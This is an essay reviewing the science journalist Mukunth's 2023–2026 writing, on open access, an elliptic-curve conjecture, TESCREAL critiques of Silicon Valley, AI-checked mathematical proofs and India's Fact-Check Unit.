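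Full disclosure might help others build missiles, which justifies removing sensitive details or showing the full report only to independent reviewers, but not letting ISRO alone decide whether it has fixed the problem. SpaceX, whose Falcon 9 is very reliable, does not publish its full failure investigations either, but American regulators oversee them. Confidential review would still leave the public without the archive Mukunth wanted, which is a good reason for ISRO to publish as much as security allows.

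### Who pays to read research

*The open access movement, to make academic papers accessible for all* (2023), the explainer that marked Mukunth's return to The Hindu, was also about access to knowledge. Part of it covered One Nation, One Subscription (ONOS), a plan for the Indian government to buy journal access centrally instead of leaving each institution to pay for its own. Mukunth reported concerns among experts that the fixed sum might still be large, that it was unclear which journals the government would include and why, and that publishers might not agree on a common price when Indian researchers had such varied interests.

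The third doubt proved the least serious. The government announced a deal with major publishers in November 2024, after five years of negotiations, according to Times Higher Education's *India journal subscription deal comes up against open access goal* (2024). The other two doubts lasted longer. The government set aside Rs 6,000 crore (60 billion rupees) for the first three years, but Qamar and Ashraf still questioned how much the scheme would cover and save in *‘ONOS’ and Expanding Access to Research Journals* (2024).

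The best defence of the scheme is that it helps readers now. Students at some universities would get access to journal papers for the first time, and they cannot wait for publishers to change how they do business. Rahul Siddharthan took this view in *One nation, one subscription*, calling the deal a welcome first step even though it fell short of the access for all Indians that its early proponents had wanted. But the money buys only the right to read. *Who owns our knowledge?*, a later article in The Hindu, objected that India still pays foreign publishers for research that its own scientists produced with public funds.

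Open-access journals are free to read, but many charge the author, the same obstacle that kept Meghnad Saha's paper out of the *Astrophysical Journal* in 1917. Siddharthan proposed in Confluence (2024) that India set up a family of journals with editors from around the world, good enough that scientists everywhere would want to publish in them. If India paid the costs, these journals might avoid charging either readers or authors. Even then, young Indian researchers would take a risk by publishing in them as long as hiring committees reward papers in famous foreign journals.

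## The blog in 2026: explaining science, and arguing about technology and AI

Mukunth kept up his blog, Root Privileges, after he returned to The Hindu. In the first three months of 2026 he posted explainers and essays on politics, technology and law. He also considered why it is hard to find readers for difficult science. In *Measuring science stories* (March 2026), he argued that Google News favours stories that many outlets cover, and that outlets mostly pick science they can understand easily or report cheaply. Publishers who want Google's traffic then pick more of the same. He advised journalists to judge a complicated story by how long readers stay on the page. Time on page suits such stories better than page views, but it also tends to be higher for longer articles, and some readers stay because they are confused.

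### Explaining a conjecture

In *The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture* (early 2026), Mukunth set out to understand an unsolved problem in number theory after dreaming about its name. The conjecture concerns elliptic curves, given by equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians want to know how many rational points such a curve has, meaning points whose coordinates are both fractions. A line through two rational points meets the curve at a third, and reflecting the third point across the x-axis gives the "sum" of the first two. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate all the others by addition. A curve has infinitely many rational points if its rank is above 0, and finitely many otherwise.

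Finding the rank directly is hard, so Mukunth turned to the easier task of counting solutions when only the remainder after dividing by a prime number p matters. His example was y² = x³ − x + 1 with p = 5, so x and y can each be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| x | x³ − x + 1 | Remainder | Values of y that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
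| 4 | 61 | 1 | 1, 4 |

This gives seven solutions. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a Cambridge computer to count solutions for many primes. A curve has about p solutions on average for a prime p, so they multiplied the ratios N_p/p, where N_p is the actual number of solutions. The product stayed fairly small for curves with finitely many rational points and kept growing for those with infinitely many. They conjectured that a curve's rank equals the order of the zero at s = 1 of its L-function, a function built from the counts for every prime. The order measures how close the function stays to zero near that point.

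Mukunth's next formula does not fit his count. He defined a_p = p + 1 − N_p as the curve's departure from the average. But this formula requires N_p to include one extra point, the "point at infinity", which no pair (x, y) represents. With that point N_5 is 8, so:

a_5 = 5 + 1 − 8 = −2

A reader who put his seven solutions into the formula would get −1. He also told readers that the L-function was closely related to the earlier product without showing how, although it takes only a line of algebra. Each ordinary prime contributes the factor 1/(1 − a_p p^(−s) + p^(1−2s)) to the L-function. At s = 1 this becomes:

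1/(1 − a_p/p + 1/p) = p/(p + 1 − a_p) = p/N_p

Each factor is therefore p/N_p, which is 5/8 for p = 5. If the product of the N_p/p ratios grows without limit, the product of the inverted ratios shrinks towards zero, which suggests why the L-function should be zero for a curve with infinitely many rational points. This reasoning is not a proof, because the infinite product does not properly converge at s = 1.

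Mukunth also ties the conjecture too closely to encryption, writing that the difficulty of proving it makes elliptic-curve encryption secure. This encryption uses curves in remainder arithmetic, where the number of points is finite, and it is secure because it is hard to work out how many times someone has added a point to itself. A proof of the conjecture would not in itself make that easier. The explainer is still much better than his 2011 post on particle accelerators, because readers can redo the central example on paper.

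*Would a quantum battery charge faster than a classical one?* (February 2026) uses a metaphor in which one child fills toy boxes one at a time and another fills neighbouring boxes in pairs. The boxes stand for 12 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and a full box is a qubit in its higher-energy state. The experimenters found that the pair method could store usable energy faster and that its advantage tended to grow with the number of qubits. Mukunth pointed out that the second child might simply have a stronger tool, and asked what was quantum about filling boxes in pairs. He explained that the experimenters had made the comparison fair and had then looked for entanglement, a link between quantum objects that ordinary boxes cannot have. He ended by admitting that he did not know why the result mattered but found it fascinating. Later that year, in *What does science in India feel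 like?*, he wrote that his articles often begin as a feeling.

Mukunth used an analogy less successfully in *Climate change and the coastline paradox* (March 2026), which he wrote after discovering that his distrust of local climate projections was out of date. He compared climate projections to a coastline, whose measured length depends on the scale of the map. A global climate model divides the Earth into cells 50–200 km across, so it gives regional averages, and scientists need further methods to produce a projection for one town. Mukunth noted that a coastline keeps revealing detail as one zooms in, while climate signals eventually stop doing so. But he also said that climate signals become less messy at smaller scales. They usually become messier, because the weather at one station varies more than a regional average does. In his own example, buildings, winds and traffic might all affect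 a temperature reading in Chennai.

### Silicon Valley and its warnings

In *That humans quest for cosmic dawn* (January 2026), Mukunth argued that power determines which discoveries emerge and who benefits from them. Effective HIV treatment existed by the mid-1990s, but patents, prices and political pressure largely confined it to richer countries and elites for years. The next month he applied the same idea to the technology industry in *Epstein or otherwise, Silicon Valley's techno-elite know what they're doing*. Philip Ball, a British science writer, had used the phrase "nerd tunnel vision" about scientists who kept ties with Jeffrey Epstein after his 2008 conviction for a sexual offence involving a minor. Mukunth thought these scientists had made a deliberate choice, and that Silicon Valley's leaders were doing the same with technology.

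He described their beliefs with the label TESCREAL, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined as a criticism. It covers seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism aims to enhance human beings with technology.
- Extropianism is an early, strongly libertarian form of transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism expects AI to surpass human intelligence and set off runaway technological change.
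- Cosmism looks forward to humans or their successors spreading through space.
- Rationalism, in this sense, is an internet community centred on the San Francisco Bay Area that tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available.
- Longtermism gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

Mukunth traced these movements back to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. He credited the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, a eugenicist. William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor and establish Silicon Valley's chip industry, later made racist and eugenicist claims while at Stanford University. From the late 1980s, transhumanists associated with the Extropy Institute promoted cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and people's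 freedom to alter their own bodies. Investors began funding longevity laboratories in the 2010s. More recently, companies have offered to screen embryos for likely intelligence, and Mukunth cited a 2025 Wall Street Journal report on a startup researching how to edit embryos' genes.

The embryo companies are Mukunth's best evidence, because people are putting money into selecting children's traits now. Huxley and Shockley are much weaker evidence about today's investors, and Mukunth conceded that Shockley's views were on the fringe even then. He also cited a 1996 e-mail in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asserted racial differences in intelligence, and asked whether it was an aberration or part of a pattern. One man's e-mail could not establish a pattern across seven movements, and Bostrom apologised for it and repudiated it in 2023.

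Mukunth mainly argued that the technology elite know the warnings in books such as *1984* and have weighed the trade-offs differently. He suggested that they may expect people in the 2040s to accept what looks dystopian today, think the dangers exaggerated or manageable, or care little for the struggle and inefficiency that such books defend. Some may welcome disorder because they can profit from it. He also allowed that they may sincerely believe longer lives and space colonies are moral imperatives, but he concluded that they are not mistaken and understand perfectly well what they are building.

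That conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can know a warning and wrongly believe the danger is manageable, without wanting the outcome. Mukunth himself called it hubris to think that reading *1984* protects anyone from repeating it. The distinction affects what critics should do, because evidence might persuade someone who has misjudged a risk but won't deter someone who wants the result. His argument is more convincing about Epstein's associates, who needed only to know about a public conviction, whereas a technology founder would have to foresee how society will change over decades.

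People covered by the label reply that it lumps opponents together. Some rationalists want governments to halt the development of advanced AI, while others under the label are racing to build it. Effective altruists have directed hundreds of millions of dollars to preventing malaria, which counts against the charge that these philosophies draw attention away from present suffering. Transhumanists distinguish parents' own choices from the state coercion of the old eugenics. Mukunth also considered it convenient for longtermists that the billions of future people they invoke cannot vote or contradict them. The longtermist philosopher William MacAskill argues instead that because future generations have no vote, people alive today should protect them.

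The first two replies make a single shared motive unlikely. The other two answer only part of Mukunth's objection. If only rich parents can afford to select embryos, their free choices could still deepen inequality, and MacAskill's argument does not settle who should decide what future people would want. Mukunth proposed that the public deliberate about whether to build such technologies at all. This is the strongest part of the essay because it does not depend on anyone's motives, as even a founder with good intentions can impose a bad decision on everyone else.

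### AI in mathematics, physics and the newsroom

At the end of that essay, Mukunth made clear that he did not want to stop the development of AI. In *The little things* (March 2026), he wrote that he was in favour of people using AI models "in some enterprises", though he did not list any. He objected to how he saw most visible users using them, such as to run scams or to announce on X that they had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. He suspected that these accounts were trying to privatise physics research and attract venture capital.

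The post begins with tungsten diboride, a hard material that shatters easily. Researchers in Shenzhen added the metal rhenium, which caused the atoms to leave gaps in a repeating pattern. The atoms could then glide past one another under stress, so the crystal bent slightly instead of breaking. Mukunth uses this to show that what people know at one scale may not hold at another. He quotes the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that knowing the fundamental laws does not let anyone reconstruct the universe from them.

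Anderson's argument is a good answer to someone who hopes to derive biology or economics from particle physics. It applies less to quantum gravity, where physicists are still looking for the fundamental law. A more direct objection to the accounts on X is that a claimed solution has little value without a derivation others can check or a prediction they can test.

Mukunth's complaint about unsupported claims does not apply to the AI results in mathematics later in 2026, which came with such checks. In August the American company Anthropic used several dozen copies of a language model to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The job took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, according to Sahdev (2026), in *The century of the checker & will it matter for India's story?*. By late November mathematicians had used AI to prove the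 Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, and to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

He had already explained why mathematicians need such checks in *On mathematics and reputation* (March 2026). The physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith had translated a paper on a theory of Higgs particles into Lean and found a significant error, although he had picked the paper partly because he thought an error unlikely. Mukunth also retold a story from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in which Lean users found a faulty step in a 1965 paper that supported crystalline cohomology, a branch of mathematics. Another mathematician found a replacement proof in the appendix of a book co-written by Arthur Ogus. When Buzzard told him, Ogus replied that the appendix also had several errors, but that he thought he could fix them.

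Mukunth's explanation was that mathematicians check whether a new result follows from older ones but tend to assume somebody has already checked those. He compared this to HeLa cells, which contaminated laboratory cultures around the world while researchers believed they were studying other cells. The comparison is fair because in both cases people built on something they had not tested. But the crystalline cohomology story concerns a gap in a written proof, and nobody thought the result itself was false. The story therefore lends little support to his suggestion that the foundations of rational inquiry may be less certain than they seem.

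A proof in Lean removes much of the reliance on reputation, because the computer checks every step no matter who wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and Sahdev describes a separate check of this kind for Fermat's theorem. Understanding a proof is harder. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) reports that many AI-powered proofs are too big for humans to digest. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that the man who wrote one of the November proofs said he did not yet fully understand it. This gives explainers a new purpose, since a correct proof may now arrive before anyone can say why it works.

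Mukunth's worry about privatised research also applies to companies whose results are correct. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) criticises OpenAI for a lack of transparency that was still causing problems two months after its first advances in mathematics. Lean can show that a theorem is true, but other researchers learn less if the company does not disclose how it found the proof.

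AI has allowed newsrooms to do some reporting on a much larger scale. *How AI empowers The Hindu to ask questions* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the newspaper's journalists have used language models in their data journalism, including an analysis of nearly 22 million voter records from three states. Mukunth's qualified approval of AI is consistent with work like this, in which reporters can check the output against the original records.

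### The Fact-Check Unit

*Spotting fakes by looking at them* (March 2026) opposed the Indian government's plan for a Fact-Check Unit. Under the 2023 Information Technology Rules, the unit would flag "fake, false or misleading" online content about the central government's business. Platforms would have to remove flagged content or add a disclaimer. Platforms that did neither could lose their "safe harbour", the legal protection against liability for what users post (Bawa, 2026, *'Important Issue'*).

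The comedian Kunal Kamra, who challenged the rules in court, had asked who would decide what was fake. According to Mukunth, the government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, replied, "When we see it, we know it is fake". Bawa's report of the Supreme Court hearing on 10 March does not include the line. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*, Mehta also told the court that the government did not intend to suppress humour, satire or criticism.

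The line reminded Mukunth of Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964) that he might never be able to define obscenity but knew it when he saw it. Lower courts applied different tests, and the justices had to watch films to decide whether they were obscene. In 1973, in *Miller v. California*, the court introduced a three-part test that depended partly on local community standards. Prosecutors responded by charging distributors in the most conservative parts of the country, so businesses had to adapt their material to the strictest market.

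This history shows how a vague standard forces publishers to guess, but the American confusion came from many courts and communities applying their own standards. India would have a single national unit, so the greater danger is that it would consistently favour the government. Mukunth mentioned the petitioners' argument that the state would be judging its own cause, which is a stronger objection than the American comparison. Truth is also easier to test than obscenity, at least where a post makes a definite factual claim. It is harder to test whether a post is "misleading", a term that Justice Gautam Patel of the Bombay High Court called "entirely subjective".

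His colleague Justice Neela Gokhale thought the fears of misuse premature. She noted that the rules did not penalise users and rejected the assumption that the unit would be biased. But a user can lose a post without being penalised. As Patel pointed out, a platform that could lose its legal protection has a reason to remove material even when it is unsure the material is unlawful.

The first of Mukunth's two alternatives is an automated system that would compare a post with official documents. If a post claimed that the government had banned something, the system would look for the shortest chain of connections between "government", "banned" and that thing. If it found none, it would give the claim a low truth score and label it unsupported. He wanted the government to publish the code so that anyone could trace a verdict to public evidence.

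The absence of an official record shows that a claim is false only if a true claim would certainly have left a record. A ban that takes effect through the official gazette would leave one, but many other government actions would not. For example, India's rules require orders to block online content to be kept confidential, so a person who truthfully says that the government has blocked a post may have no public document to cite. A reporter who obtained the unpublished findings on a failed rocket launch, the kind of report that Mukunth had asked India's space agency to release two months earlier, would have the same problem. The government would gain a new reason to keep records secret, because secrecy would make accurate reports look unsupported.

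A chain of connections doesn't prove a claim either. An official notice denying a ban would contain all the words the system was looking for, so the system would also have to identify how the document relates them. Mukunth's proposal could help readers find evidence if the label said only that the system had found no official record, but platforms should not use it to decide what to remove.

His second alternative comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to deal with systemic risks, such as those to public health and democratic debate. As Mukunth described it, platforms watch how fast a claim spreads and whether networks of accounts are working together to push it, so officials don't have to rule on every post. This is the better of his two ideas, because a network of fake accounts is deceptive whatever its message. How fast a claim spreads is a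 poorer guide, since a true flood warning may also spread quickly. Someone must still decide what counts as a systemic risk, and a government that controlled that decision could use it against critics.

The courts have so far kept the unit from operating. Patel and Gokhale disagreed in January 2024, and in September a third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel, so the provisions were struck down. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling. This means the government cannot run the unit while the case continues, as the Association of Indian Magazines, one of the petitioners, said in Moneylife's *Fact Check Unit Row* (2026). Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*, last updated on the day of the hearing, lists the case as pending. Kamra has brought a separate case against Sahyog, a government portal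 for sending takedown notices to platforms. The Bombay High Court adjourned that case indefinitely in September, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026).

At the March hearing, Chief Justice Surya Kant called for clear guidelines and said fake news could damage institutions. The judges said they would set principles for curbing misinformation, so they may create new limits on online speech even if they reject the Fact-Check Unit.
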